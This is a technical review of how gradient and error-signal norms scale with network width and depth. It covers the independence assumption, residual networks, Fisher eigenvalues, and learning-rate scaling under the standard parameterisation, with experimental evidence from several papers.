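Yang's counterexample is a network with two hidden layers and an activation function that squares its input. Its output is the plain average of the final activations, with no random readout. The error signal at the last hidden layer is therefore proportional to that layer's preactivations h. The independence assumption predicts that, one step further back, the entries have mean 0 and mean square 4 (in units that remove the width). Yang showed that their mean is actually 2. This adds 4 to the predicted mean square, for a total of 8, so the error signal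 is √2 times longer than predicted.

Yang's theorem can still apply to a network with tied weights, meaning one that uses the same matrix in several places. It covers recurrent networks, which apply the same matrix at every time step, because their readout is separate. The theorem treats the backward uses of the matrix as independent of the forward uses, but not of one another. A language model that reuses its embedding matrix as its readout breaks the condition that the readout be separate. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the prediction may still be correct. An earlier proof, in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019), excludes networks that use both a matrix and its transpose in the forward pass, as some autoencoders do.

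Even where the assumption fails, the error signal cannot grow with n at initialisation and fixed depth if the activation function has a bounded slope, as ReLU and tanh do. The spectral norm of a hidden matrix stays at about 2σ as n grows, so Wᵀδ can be at most about 2σ times as long as δ, however closely W and δ are related. Correlation between them can therefore lengthen the error signal by at most a constant factor per layer.

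### Fluctuations in narrow and deep networks

The recursion gives an average over random draws of the weights, and for ReLU this average is exact at any width. In *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, Hanin (2018) proved that with weight variance 2/fan-in, the mean square of each derivative of an output with respect to an input is exactly one over the number of inputs, with no independence assumption. The proof uses the fact that if the weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, each ReLU unit is on half of the time, whatever its input. *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives similar norm results for activations and gradients without assumptions about the data distribution.

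A single network deviates from the average. With ReLU, the squared length of the error signal in a layer of width n is a mean of n terms, each of which is zero half of the time and twice a squared Gaussian otherwise. One such term has mean 1 and variance 5, so each layer adds a relative variance of about 5/n. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved what these deviations add up to for a vector pushed forward through the network's derivatives. The logarithm of its squared length is approximately Gaussian, with mean −β/2 and variance β, where β is 5 times the sum of 1/width over the layers. The error signal travels back through the same matrices and has the same variance per layer, so the result gives these figures for it:

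| Layers | Width | β | Median length (root mean square = 1) | One standard deviation, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| 240 | 300 | 4 | 0.37 | 2.7 |

The networks in the last row have the same shape as those Schoenholz and colleagues tested. Their networks used a different activation function, so the numbers are only a guide, but fluctuations of this size fit the deviations they saw near χ = 1. The median falls below 1 because a few networks have error signals with very large norms, which keep the average up.

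Hanin distinguished two ways such fluctuations can hurt training. If the gradients differ between random draws of a network, an engineer can still choose a learning rate for each draw. If they differ widely among the weights of one network, no single learning rate suits all of them. Hanin showed that both problems appear when the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers is large. For a fixed depth and a fixed total number of units, this sum is smallest when all layers are equally wide, so a single narrow layer can add more to the sum than extra width in the other layers removes.

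These exact results depend on ReLU, but *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) finds that the leading fluctuations also scale as depth over width, L/n, for other activation functions. It also finds that finite width can shift the average as well as cause fluctuations around it. The weights do not have to be Gaussian either. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that at fixed depth and large width, a broad class of random matrices with variance 2/n gives the same spectral norm for the input-output derivatives as Gaussian matrices.

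### Residual connections

In a residual network, the error signal has two routes back through each block. The skip connection passes it on unchanged, and the block adds a contribution of its own:

δ_before = δ_after + Jᵀ δ_after.

Here δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the block's output with respect to its input. If the block's contribution to the error signal is as long as δ and points in an independent direction, the squared length of the signal doubles at every block. Without normalisation, the norm of the error signal therefore grows by a factor of 4,096 over 24 blocks, as the activations do in the forward pass. The 1/√L multipliers described for the forward pass keep this factor below √e, or about 1.65.

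The growth is slower if the activation function saturates. With tanh blocks, the residual stream's norm grows from block to block, so fewer units keep a sizeable slope and each block contributes less. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) found subexponential and polynomial scaling with depth in residual networks, where plain tanh networks scale exponentially. It also found that He and colleagues' weight variance is not the best choice for residual networks, because the best variance depends on the depth.

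With RMSNorm, the derivative of each block is also divided by the RMS size of the stream. If the updates are independent, that size is √(1+l) after l blocks, so on the backward pass the next block adds a vector 1/√(1+l) times as long as the error signal. Combining these contributions from the output back, and including the final normalisation before the readout, gives an error signal of length about 1/√(1+l) after l blocks. In a 24-block model, its length is about 0.2 at the top and 1 at the embedding. The stream's length is about √n·√(1+l), so the product of the two lengths is about √n at every depth. The length of the error signal does not depend on the width.

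### After training begins

All of these derivations describe random weights. Training first changes the error signal at the logits, where the backward pass starts, because the predicted probabilities approach the correct ones. If a ten-class network gives the right class a probability of 0.99, this error signal has a norm of about 0.01, roughly 90 times smaller than at the start of training. If wider networks fit the data faster, their error signals shrink sooner, so width affects the norm through the loss.

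One step of gradient descent with learning rate η also changes the readout matrix, subtracting η δ xᵀ, where x is the last hidden layer's activation vector and δ is the error at the logits. On the next backward pass, this update adds a vector along x of length about η‖δ‖²‖x‖, which scales as η√n. If η is fixed, this vector eventually outgrows the initial weights' contribution, and the error signal's length scales as √n. If η falls as 1/n, the vector's length shrinks as 1/√n, and the error signal's length stays Θ(1) over a fixed number of steps. The √n estimate assumes that successive updates line up, but Kalra and Barkeshli note that the alignment between updates and activations is low early in training and never becomes complete.

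An experiment by Haas and colleagues gives indirect evidence on this question. They trained a three-layer MLP under the standard parameterisation with a learning rate of 0.0001 at every width n, and measured ΔWx, the change that a layer's weight update makes to its output. The first layer's input is fixed, so its ΔWx scales with the entries of the error signal. Infinite-width theory predicts that this change does not depend on width, which would mean error entries of order one and an error norm of order √n. The measured change fell as 1/√n, which fits an error signal of constant norm. In the hidden layer, the theory predicts growth proportional to n, and the measured growth was also smaller than predicted by a factor of √n.

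The small learning rate probably explains the gap. At width 4,096, with an activation vector of length 64, one step at that rate adds a vector of length about 0.006 to an error signal of length about 1. It would take more than 150 steps in the same direction for the added part to become as long as the original signal. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step would add a vector of length 6. Haas and colleagues recovered the predicted exponents in a modified version of the test, even at small widths, so the theory is not wrong. But a narrow network with a small learning rate can stay close to its initial scaling for some time.

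There is less direct evidence on depth. McGreivy trained small ReLU networks on MNIST for five epochs and reports that when gradients started at similar sizes across layers, they stayed similar, even when training became unstable. The test used only one width, so it doesn't show how gradients scale with width.

Ye, Hu and Tang (2026), in *Architecture-driven Shift*, apply the scaling to networks that learn a second task after a first. They take the spectral norm of a weight gradient to grow as the square root of the width of the layer below, and attribute the growth to the activations. They state the condition that the variance of the weights far exceeds their squared mean. This is too weak to keep the error signal stable, because a ReLU network with σ² = 4 also meets it, and its error signal's squared length doubles at every layer. They used the scaling to predict how much a network's outputs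 on the old task would shift, and across more than 175 architectures the rank correlation between predicted and measured shifts was at least 0.73. The prediction also includes terms for the length of the training path and the conflict between tasks, so the correlation is weak evidence about the error signal.

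## How fast do gradient norms grow, layer by layer?

The gradient of a weight matrix has norm ‖δ‖ · ‖x‖, where x is the vector the matrix multiplies and δ is the error signal at its output. Under the standard parameterisation, every error signal has norm Θ(1) at initialisation. The norm of x is Θ(√n) if x comes from a hidden layer of width n, and does not depend on n if x is the network's input. Dividing the gradient norm by the square root of the number of entries gives the typical size of an entry.

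| Weight matrix | Shape | ‖δ‖ | ‖x‖ | Gradient norm | RMS entry size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | n × 3,072 | Θ(1) | Θ(1) | Θ(1) | Θ(1/√n) |
| Hidden | n × n | Θ(1) | Θ(√n) | Θ(√n) | Θ(1/√n) |
| Readout | 10 × n | Θ(1) | Θ(√n) | Θ(√n) | Θ(1) |

All three rows follow from the same rule, that the gradient's norm is proportional to √fan-in and its entry size to 1/√fan-out. The rule also covers layers of unequal width. For example, the gradient norm is about 32 for a matrix from a 1,024-unit layer to a 4,096-unit layer, and about 64 for a matrix in the opposite direction.

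The gradient norms of biases and embeddings do not grow with width. The gradient with respect to a hidden bias vector is δ, so its norm is Θ(1). The input to an embedding matrix is a single 1 among zeros, so for one token the gradient norm equals ‖δ‖, and only that token's embedding has a non-zero gradient.

### The same network at two widths

The ReLU network from the earlier examples has weight variance 2/fan-in, 3,072 inputs of RMS size 1 and ten outputs, and we assume that every error signal has length 1.

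| | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Input matrix: gradient norm | 55 | 55 |
| Input matrix: typical entry | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Hidden matrix: gradient norm | 32 | 64 |
| Hidden matrix: typical entry | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Readout matrix: gradient norm | 32 | 64 |
| Readout matrix: typical entry | 0.32 | 0.32 |

When the width grows from 1,024 to 4,096, the norm of a hidden weight matrix's gradient doubles, while each entry of the gradient halves. The wider matrix has 16 times as many entries, and the square of each is a quarter as large, so the sum of squares is four times as large and its square root, the norm, is twice as large.

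Most of the apparent disagreement between papers comes from measuring different quantities. For hidden layers, Everett and colleagues and Haas and colleagues report that gradient entries scale as 1/√n, while Ye and colleagues report that a gradient norm scales as √n.

*The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks* proves that in a wide ReLU network the gradient of every weight matrix has about the same norm, which is the length of the network's input times the length of the error at the last ReLU layer. This result differs in having no factor of √n, because the paper draws its weights with variance 2/fan-out, although it also calls this He initialisation. With this variance, the activations keep the input's length, here 55, at any width.

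Whether the hidden gradients grow with width in that network depends on the variance of the readout weights. If the variance is 2/fan-in, the hidden gradient norms stay at about 55. If it is 2/10, following the fan-out rule, the error at the last ReLU layer grows as √n, so the hidden gradient norms are about 560 at width 1,024 and 1,120 at width 4,096.

### Why the norm can be equal at every depth

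In the table, every hidden matrix has the same gradient norm because the example keeps the error signal at length 1 throughout. In a linear network, layers of equal width have the same gradient norm even when the error signal shrinks or grows from layer to layer.

Suppose the weights have variance σ²/fan-in and the input has an RMS size of 1. Each hidden matrix multiplies the length of a vector by about σ, in either direction. The activations that enter layer l have passed through l − 1 matrices, and the error signal at its output has come back through the L + 1 − l matrices above it. That makes L factors of σ in total, whatever l is:

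‖∂ℒ/∂W^l‖ ≈ σ^L · √n · ‖δ^(L+1)‖.

The formula holds for the hidden and readout matrices, and for the input matrix if √3,072 replaces √n. The product includes every matrix in the network except W^l. Moving up a layer removes a factor of σ from the error signal's path and adds one to the activations' path.

Glorot and Bengio derived this equality and checked it on tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer, trained on synthetic images of geometric shapes. Under the uniform recipe they criticised, σ² is 1/3. From the second weight matrix to the fifth, the formula predicts that the incoming activations shrink by a factor of 5.2 and the error signal grows by the same factor. At initialisation, their histograms showed the error signal shrinking as it moved backward, while the weight gradients had roughly the same spread in every layer. During training, the gradients of different layers separated,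 with larger ones in the lower layers, and the gap was wider with the uniform recipe than with their own.

The cancellation also works for ReLU, because a ReLU layer multiplies lengths by the same factor, σ/√2, in the forward and backward passes. This explains why the weight gradients McGreivy measured in ReLU networks were level across layers. McGreivy also trained such networks without biases, choosing each learning rate so that the first update was the same size relative to the weights. Large gains slowed learning and small ones stopped it. Dividing the logits by the accumulated gain made the loss curves identical at every gain, so the harm came from the output scale, not the activations inside the network.

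With tanh the cancellation fails, because activations between −1 and 1 cannot grow to offset a growing error signal. In McGreivy's ten-layer tanh networks, the weight gradients exploded toward the earlier layers for gains above 1 but stayed level at smaller gains, where tanh is nearly linear. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) gives the general result that when the activation norm settles at a fixed multiple of √n, the weight gradients follow the same profile across depth as the error signal. This fits the exponential change in weight-gradient norm that Schoenholz and colleagues measured in 240-layer networks.

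None of this alters the growth with width. The factor of √n multiplies every hidden layer, whether or not the layers are equal.

### Averaging over a minibatch

For a batch of B examples, write δᵢ and xᵢ for the two vectors that example i produces at some weight matrix. The averaged gradient is G = (1/B) Σᵢ δᵢxᵢᵀ, and multiplying out its squared norm gives

‖G‖² = (1/B²) Σᵢⱼ (δᵢ·δⱼ)(xᵢ·xⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of examples, including each example with itself. In a language model the same formula holds with tokens in place of examples.

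*Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2018) uses recursions like those for the norms to calculate how the dot products scale with the width n of a wide random network. The dot product of two activation vectors is proportional to n, and the dot product of two error signals does not depend on n. In a ReLU network, the activation dot product divided by n is well above zero even for unrelated inputs, because activations are never negative. For example, two perpendicular inputs give first-layer activations with a cosine similarity of about 1/π, or 0.32.

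So for a fixed batch, every pair contributes a term proportional to n, and ‖G‖ grows as √n unless the terms cancel exactly. Averaging changes the constant in front. Let c be the average of (δᵢ·δⱼ)(xᵢ·xⱼ)/n over pairs of different examples. With error signals of length 1 and activations of RMS size 1,

‖G‖² ≈ n · [1/B + (1 − 1/B) c].

| Batch size | c | Norm at width 1,024 | Norm at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
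| 1 | (no pairs) | 32 | 64 |
| 64 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 11 | 22 |
| Very large | 0.1 | 10 | 20 |

The norm doubles from each row to the next. It would stop growing if c were zero and the batch grew in proportion to the width. For example, a batch of 64 at width 1,024 and one of 256 at width 4,096 would both give a norm of 4. Any positive c that does not shrink with width makes the norm grow as √n again, however large the batch.

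In a classifier, the readout gradients from different examples can nearly cancel at the start of training. Suppose a ten-class network gives every class a probability of 0.1. The logit errors of two examples then have a dot product of 0.9 if the examples share a class and −0.1 if they don't. Over a batch with equal numbers from each class, these average to zero, so the readout gradient would vanish if all the examples had the same activation vector. The remaining gradient comes from differences between the classes' average activation vectors. If the network maps the classes to different activations, the lengths of those differences are also proportional to √n, so the gradient still grows with width, though it is smaller at any given width than it would be without the cancellation.

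### The effective rank of a batch gradient

The spectral and Frobenius norms are equal for a single example's gradient, but they can differ for the average of B gradients, which can have rank up to B. The gap matters because the spectral norm limits how far a weight update can move the activations.

Yang and colleagues measured the gap between the gradient's Frobenius and spectral norms in three-layer MLPs with hidden layers of 300 units, using random subsets of CIFAR-10 of various sizes. They used the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, which is 1 for a single example and at most 300 for this matrix. It stayed below 10 even for large batches, with both ReLU and tanh, and the curves looked similar after training. At a stable rank of 10, the Frobenius norm is 3.2 times the spectral norm; it would be 17 times if the gradient were spread evenly over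 all 300 directions. The updates also stayed well aligned with the incoming activation vectors as the batch grew.

The experiment used only one width, so it does not show whether the stable rank changes as networks widen. At a fixed batch size B, the stable rank cannot change much because it never exceeds B, so the spectral norm of the batch gradient must grow at the same √n rate as the Frobenius norm. If the batch size grows with the model, any change in the stable rank has to be measured.

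### Adding up the layers

Training logs usually report one number, the norm of the gradient over all parameters together. For a single example with error signals of length 1, the squared norms in a network with L hidden layers add up to

3,072 + L · n.

The first term comes from the input matrix, and each of the L matrices above it adds n, so for large n the squared total norm is proportional to depth times width. With ten hidden layers, the total norm is 115 at width 1,024 and 210 at width 4,096. It grows by a factor of 1.8 rather than 2 because the input matrix's contribution stays fixed. A power law fitted to these two norms would have an exponent of 0.43, even though the hidden gradients follow the √n law exactly.

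For a network with a single output f, the sum is the diagonal of the neural tangent kernel. This kernel compares two inputs x and x′ by the dot product of the output's gradients, ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), taken over all the parameters, so its diagonal, where x = x′, is the squared gradient norm of the output. The diagonal determines how strongly the network responds to training, because a small gradient step on example x with learning rate η changes f(x) by −η times the kernel's diagonal times the slope of the loss with respect to f(x). At η = 0.001, such a step moves the output of the ten-layer network above by about 13 times the slope at width 1,024 and about 44 times at width 4,096.

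The kernel therefore diverges as a standard network widens. Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020), in *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization*, point out that the weights' contribution grows in proportion to width while the biases' contribution stays constant, so biases should matter less to training in wider networks. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) divides the kernel by the width n to get a finite limit. For one hidden layer, that limit is the average of φ(wx)φ(wx′) over random weights w. This is the readout's contribution alone, because the input matrix's contribution is Θ(1) and vanishes after the division.

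### The largest Fisher eigenvalue

The Fisher information matrix combines the same output gradients into a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. With squared-error loss, it is the sum over outputs, averaged over T training examples, of ∇f ∇fᵀ. Its eigenvalues measure how much the outputs change, on average over the examples, when the parameters move a small distance along the corresponding eigenvectors. Where the training error is zero, the Fisher matrix equals the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so the loss curves steeply in directions with large eigenvalues.

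Karakida and colleagues derived the eigenvalue statistics for wide random networks in the standard parameterisation, using the gradient independence assumption. The mean eigenvalue falls as 1/n, and the largest grows in proportion to n. The mean follows from the gradient norms, because the eigenvalues add up to the total squared gradient norm of the outputs, which grows as n, while the number of parameters grows as n². Most directions in parameter space are therefore almost flat in a wide network, and a few are very steep.

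Their formula for the largest eigenvalue has the same shape as the minibatch formula:

λ_max ≈ n · [κ_same/T + (1 − 1/T) κ_diff].

Here n · κ_same is the squared gradient norm of one output for one example, and n · κ_diff is the dot product of that output's gradients for two different examples. Neither κ depends on the width, but both are sums over layers, so the largest eigenvalue grows with depth as well as width. With many examples, only κ_diff matters. A wide network has a steep direction because the gradients of different examples share a component, and moving the parameters along it changes the output for all of them.

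Karakida and colleagues exclude networks with an odd activation function such as tanh, no biases and uncorrelated inputs, because the activations of different examples are then nearly perpendicular and κ_diff is zero. Their result also requires a fixed number of outputs. If that number grows with the width, they show only that the largest eigenvalue grows at least as fast as n and at most as fast as n².

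Because of the steep direction, the largest stable learning rate for gradient descent falls as 1/n, as *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) also assumes.

### Has anyone measured it?

Few published experiments measure how gradient norm changes with width. Experiments by Glorot and Bengio and by McGreivy compared layers within networks of a single width, so they test the cancellation but not the growth with width.

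The best direct test is a by-product of Karakida and colleagues' computation of Fisher eigenvalues for random networks. The networks had two hidden layers, tanh, ReLU or linear activations, and a range of widths, and the computation used 100 random draws of the weights and 100 Gaussian inputs. The measured mean eigenvalue matched the theory even at small widths. Multiplying it by the number of parameters gives the average total squared gradient norm, so the match confirms that the squared norm grows in proportion to the width n at initialisation.

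Other evidence is indirect. In Haas and colleagues' experiment with a small learning rate, updating a hidden layer changed the entries of its output by an amount that grew as √n. If the update is aligned with the layer's input, this implies a gradient norm proportional to √n. Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, report experiments in which the largest stable learning rate falls as 1/n, as expected from the growth of the kernel. The correlations that Ye and colleagues report are also weak evidence, because the width exponent in their formula is the 1/2 from the gradient norm plus a constant that they calibrate on data.

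At least one relevant log exists for language models. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) tracks the total gradient norm, before clipping to a maximum of 1, throughout the pretraining of GPT models at six widths, including 512, 1,024 and 1,536. The paper uses the curves to look for instability, such as persistent growth or repeated extreme spikes, rather than to measure how the norm scales. Such a log would be a weak test of the √n law because the total includes embedding gradients that do not grow with width. Wide and narrow models also reach different losses during training, which changes the error signal at the logits.

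## What goes wrong when a standard network is made wider?

At initialisation, the activations and logits of a standard network have entries of order one at any width. Problems begin with the first update, when gradient descent changes each weight matrix by the learning rate η times the gradient. The updated matrix then multiplies an activation vector whose norm is of order √n, where n is the width. Width therefore affects the change in the layer's output through both the size of the gradient and the norm of the activation vector.

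### One gradient step

On a single training example, one step subtracts ηδxᵀ from a weight matrix, where x is the matrix's input and δ is the error signal at its output. If the same x comes through again, the output changes by

ΔW x = −η δ (xᵀx) = −η ‖x‖² δ.

For hidden activations, ‖x‖² is about n, and ‖δ‖ is about 1 at every layer, so the ten logits change by an amount of order ηn. At a hidden layer, δ has n entries of about 1/√n, so each pre-activation changes by about η√n. At the input layer, ‖x‖² is 3,072 at any width, so each pre-activation changes by about 3,072η/√n, which shrinks as the network widens.

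With η = 0.001, one step at width 1,024 changes the logits by about 1 and each hidden pre-activation by about 0.03. At width 4,096, the same step changes the logits by about 4 and each hidden pre-activation by about 0.06. Before the step, the logits had a typical size of only 1.4.

These figures are for each matrix separately. Updates to the hidden matrices also change the output, so the total change in the logits is proportional to depth times width, as is the diagonal of the tangent kernel.

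### Why updates add up faster than the starting weights

At initialisation, the n terms Wᵢⱼxⱼ of a pre-activation have random signs, so their sum grows only as √n times the size of one term. The update changes Wᵢⱼ by −ηδᵢxⱼ, which adds −ηδᵢxⱼ² to each term. These additions all have the same sign because xⱼ² is never negative, so their sum grows as n times the size of one addition.

At width 4,096, a sum of terms with random signs is about 64 times as large as one term, while a sum of equal terms is 4,096 times as large. Suppose the starting weights have a typical size of 1/64, and an update changes each of them by 1/4,096, with the same sign as the corresponding entry of x. Each change is about 64 times smaller than the weight, but together the changes move the pre-activation by about 1, as much as all the starting weights contributed. This matching of an update to the vector it multiplies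 is called alignment.

The update also changes the logits for other inputs. For an input with activations x′, the change is proportional to x·x′ instead of ‖x‖². In a ReLU network, x·x′ also grows in proportion to n, even for unrelated inputs, so a step on one image moves the logits of other images by an amount of order ηn.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues give a minimal example. A network multiplies a single number x by a vector U, whose n entries have variance 1, and then takes the dot product with a readout vector V, whose entries have variance 1/n. Its output is (V·U)x, where V·U is a sum of random-sign terms and has a size of about 1. One step with a learning rate of 1 turns V into V + θU and U into U + θV, where θ is a number of order one that depends on the example and the loss. The output becomes

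(V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x.

The term U·U is a sum of n squares and is about n, while V·V is about 1. At width 1,024 the output jumps from about x to about 1,024θx, almost entirely because of the readout's update. Glorot and Bengio's initialisation would prevent this jump here, because it makes the entries of U shrink with width. But if the network also normalises its hidden vector, the vector's length returns to √n and the output again becomes very large.

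### The learning-rate dilemma

As a network widens, its readout and hidden layers need different reductions in the learning rate η. The logits stay stable if η falls as 1/n, where n is the width, while the hidden layers need it to fall only as 1/√n. According to Everett and colleagues, a single learning rate forces a choice between two bad options.

The table starts from a network of width 1,024 with a learning rate of 0.001, where one step changes each hidden pre-activation by 0.032 and the logits by 1. It then shows one step at width 16,384 under three learning-rate rules.

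| Rule | Rate at width 16,384 | Change in a hidden pre-activation | Change in the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.001 | 0.128 | 16 |
| Falls as 1/√n | 0.00025 | 0.032 | 4 |
| Falls as 1/n | 0.0000625 | 0.008 | 1 |

A learning rate of 1/n keeps the output stable, but the changes in hidden activations shrink as 1/√n, and in the infinite-width limit the hidden layers stop learning (the kernel regime). The network still fits its data because the many tiny hidden changes push the logits in the same direction. A learning rate of 1/√n keeps the hidden changes the same size at every width, but the logits then diverge as √n. The input layer's changes shrink with width at both rates, as 1/n at the higher rate and as n^(−3/2) at the lower one.

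The mismatch is hard to detect in small models, because constant factors can hide a difference in exponents until the network is very wide. Everett and colleagues consider this a particular risk for large models that a laboratory can afford to train only once. Haas and colleagues found an extreme case in their three-layer MLP with a fixed learning rate of 0.0001. They extrapolated the measured trends and estimated that the infinite-width exponents would dominate only at a width of about 40 million.

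### What happened on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues trained a ReLU MLP with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 8,192, trying many learning rates at each width. They trained for 20 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and cross-entropy loss, and compared training losses so that overfitting would not affect the result. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten across these widths. The rate that suited the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest, or made it diverge.

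The width rose 32-fold, so a learning rate that fell as 1/n would have dropped by a factor of 32, and one that fell as 1/√n by a factor of about 6. The tenfold drop lies between the two and corresponds to an exponent of about −0.66. This rough estimate suggests that the best learning rate falls more slowly with width than stable logits would require.

Transformers behaved similarly. With a small learning rate, wider standard models trained better until the pattern broke at width 2,048. With a large rate, the wider models did worse. On a German-to-English translation task, Yang and colleagues tuned a quarter-width model using 64 random combinations of settings. When they copied the best ones to the full-width model, training diverged. The same happened with a 211-million-parameter model for English-to-German translation.

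Yang and colleagues also plotted how far different quantities in a Transformer moved from their initial values over the first four steps of training with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient so that every weight moves by about the learning rate. Under the standard parameterisation, the changes in the logits and the attention logits (the dot products that determine how much each token draws on the others) grew with width after a single step, but the changes in the word embeddings did not. A learning rate low enough to keep the logits of a very wide model stable would therefore leave its embeddings almost unchanged from their random starting values.

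### Tuned rates fall more slowly than 1/n

Haas and colleagues found that the best learning rate for a wide standard network often falls at about 1/√n, where n is the width, both in MLPs trained on handwritten digits and in GPT-style language models. At these rates, the networks train stably and their hidden layers learn. If stable logits were essential, the best learning rate would have to fall as 1/n.

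The gap between the predicted and the best rate may come from finite-width errors that build up over many layers or a long training run. However, the gap was larger in MLPs that had only two weight matrices and were trained for a single pass through the data.

Haas and colleagues also considered the catapult effect. At a moderately high learning rate, the loss of a finite network can rise for a few steps while the loss surface flattens, before training stabilises. Earlier work had explained this in small linear networks under the neural tangent parameterisation. Haas and colleagues repeated the analysis for the standard parameterisation with squared error. Both the loss and its curvature grew early in training unless the learning rate fell as 1/n, and the largest stable rate in their simulations did fall as 1/n. The catapult effect therefore can't account for a rate of 1/√n.

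Everett and colleagues suggest that the logits grow more slowly than the theory predicts because updates align with activations less than it assumes. Haas and colleagues suggest that the logits do grow as predicted, but that cross-entropy training can tolerate the growth.

### Everett and colleagues' case for weaker alignment

Without alignment, the readout's update would change the logits by about η√n instead of ηn, and a learning rate of 1/√n would keep them stable. The two changes differ by a factor of √n, which is also the gap between theory and practice.

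Alignment is exact for one update and the example that produced it, as the formula for ΔW x shows. The question is what happens after thousands of updates from different batches, which may point in different directions while the activations themselves move. To find out, Everett and colleagues defined the log alignment ratio of a layer:

A = log_(fan-in) [ ‖Wx‖ / (‖W‖ · ‖x‖) ],

where every norm is an RMS size, W is the layer's current weight matrix and x its current input. If W is random relative to x, the fraction equals √fan-in and A is 0.5. If every row of W points along x, the fraction equals the fan-in and A is 1. At width 4,096, a value of 0.7 means that the layer's output is about 5 times as large as random weights of the same size would give. The factor is about 12 at 0.8, and 64 at 1.

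Everett and colleagues tracked this ratio over 50,000 training steps in Transformers with eight blocks, trained with Adam on web text at close to the best single learning rate. In the model with width 4,096 and 1.9 billion parameters, the ratio started at 0.5 in every layer, as expected, and then varied considerably during training. It never exceeded 0.8 in the feed-forward layers. In the readout layer, it peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 under the standard parameterisation. Under the maximal update parameterisation, where the readout starts much smaller, it peaked above 0.9 and then fell. Three model sizes gave similar values. The runs with SGD were too unstable to interpret.

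They concluded that the theory may be too conservative, but did not derive a new learning-rate rule from their measurements. Alignment changes during training, differs between layers of the same type, and depends on the learning rate.

Learning-rate sweeps by Everett and colleagues supported strong alignment. In theory, Adam's stable learning rate for the hidden and readout layers scales with width n as 1/n with full alignment and as 1/√n with none. The researchers built each of these rules into their models, let the embedding layer follow its own rule, and looked for any leftover trend in the best rate across widths from 128 to 16,384. Under the full-alignment rule, almost no trend remained, and the leftover exponent was −0.05 for the standard parameterisation. Under the no-alignment rule, the best rate still fell with width, with exponents between −0.58 and −0.69 in three of the four parameterisations.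 However, the no-alignment rule gave slightly lower losses in some parameterisations.

### Haas and colleagues' measurements

Haas and colleagues split the change in a layer's output into two parts:

Δh = (ΔW) x + W₀ (Δx),

where W₀ is the initial matrix, ΔW is everything that training has added to it, x is the current input to the layer, and Δx is the change in that input since the start. The first part is the effect of the layer's own update, and the second passes on changes from the layers below. For each part, they computed a ratio of the form

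‖ΔW x‖ / (‖ΔW‖_op · ‖x‖),

where the vectors are measured by RMS size and ‖ΔW‖_op is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch them. The ratio is 1 when x lies along the direction that ΔW stretches most, and smaller otherwise. If the infinite-width theory is right, it does not depend on width. If alignment is lost at large width, it falls as 1/√n.

They trained Transformers under the standard parameterisation with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, at several widths. After the first step, the ratio for ΔW had a width exponent of 0.01 in the last normalisation layer and −0.08 in both a feed-forward layer and the readout. A 16-fold increase in width lowers the ratio by about 20% if the exponent is −0.08 and by 75% if it is −0.5. After about 2,000 batches the ratios had declined at every width, but their width exponents were still much closer to 0 than to −0.5.

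The second part matters most at the readout. Haas and colleagues found that the alignment between the readout's initial weights and the change in the last hidden activations also depended little on width. This alignment is expected because the error signal reaches the hidden layers through the readout weights, so updates to those layers push the activations along the same weights. If each activation changes by an amount of order one, and the readout weights have size 1/√n, the aligned changes together shift the logits by order √n. Everett and colleagues had assumed that this alignment stays weak, which let them combine an ordinary readout with hidden layers that learn at any width.

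### Why the two measurements disagree

The log alignment ratio uses the whole weight matrix W, including its random starting values. These values account for most of the size of W even when the update determines much of what the layer does.

In a hidden layer of width 4,096, starting weights of size 1/64 produce pre-activations of size 1. If training adds a perfectly aligned update with entries of size 1/4,096, the update on its own would also produce pre-activations of size 1. The combined output has a typical size of √2, while the size of W barely changes. The fraction inside the logarithm is therefore about 90, and the log alignment ratio rises only from 0.50 to 0.54. Everett and colleagues' moderate values are therefore not evidence that the updates are poorly aligned, although they do describe the actual size of the activations, which the team set out to track.

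The choice of norm also matters. If training makes many updates in perpendicular directions, the RMS size of ΔW keeps rising, even though a given x interacts with only a few of those directions. The ratio of RMS sizes then falls even if each update was perfectly aligned with the input that produced it. Haas and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the largest stretching factor of ΔW, which does not grow just because there are more directions.

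Their ratio does not show how large the stretching factor is. If successive updates point in different directions, the factor could grow more slowly than the theory assumes, which would allow higher learning rates without changing the ratio. Measuring ΔW x directly is therefore safer. Haas and colleagues did this for three-layer MLPs on CIFAR-10, with a small learning rate that fell as 1/√n. The size of ΔW x stayed constant across widths in the hidden layer, fell as 1/n in the input layer, and grew as √n in the readout. All three scalings match full alignment, and the exponents were already accurate at a width of about 512.

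Haas and colleagues also tracked alignment for only 2,000 batches, 4% of the 50,000 steps in Everett and colleagues' runs, so their measurements don't show whether a width-dependent loss of alignment appears late in training.

### Why cross-entropy tolerates diverging logits

The loss affects training only through the error at the logits. Under squared error, this error and the next update grow with the logits. Under cross-entropy, the error's length never exceeds √2, however large the logits are.

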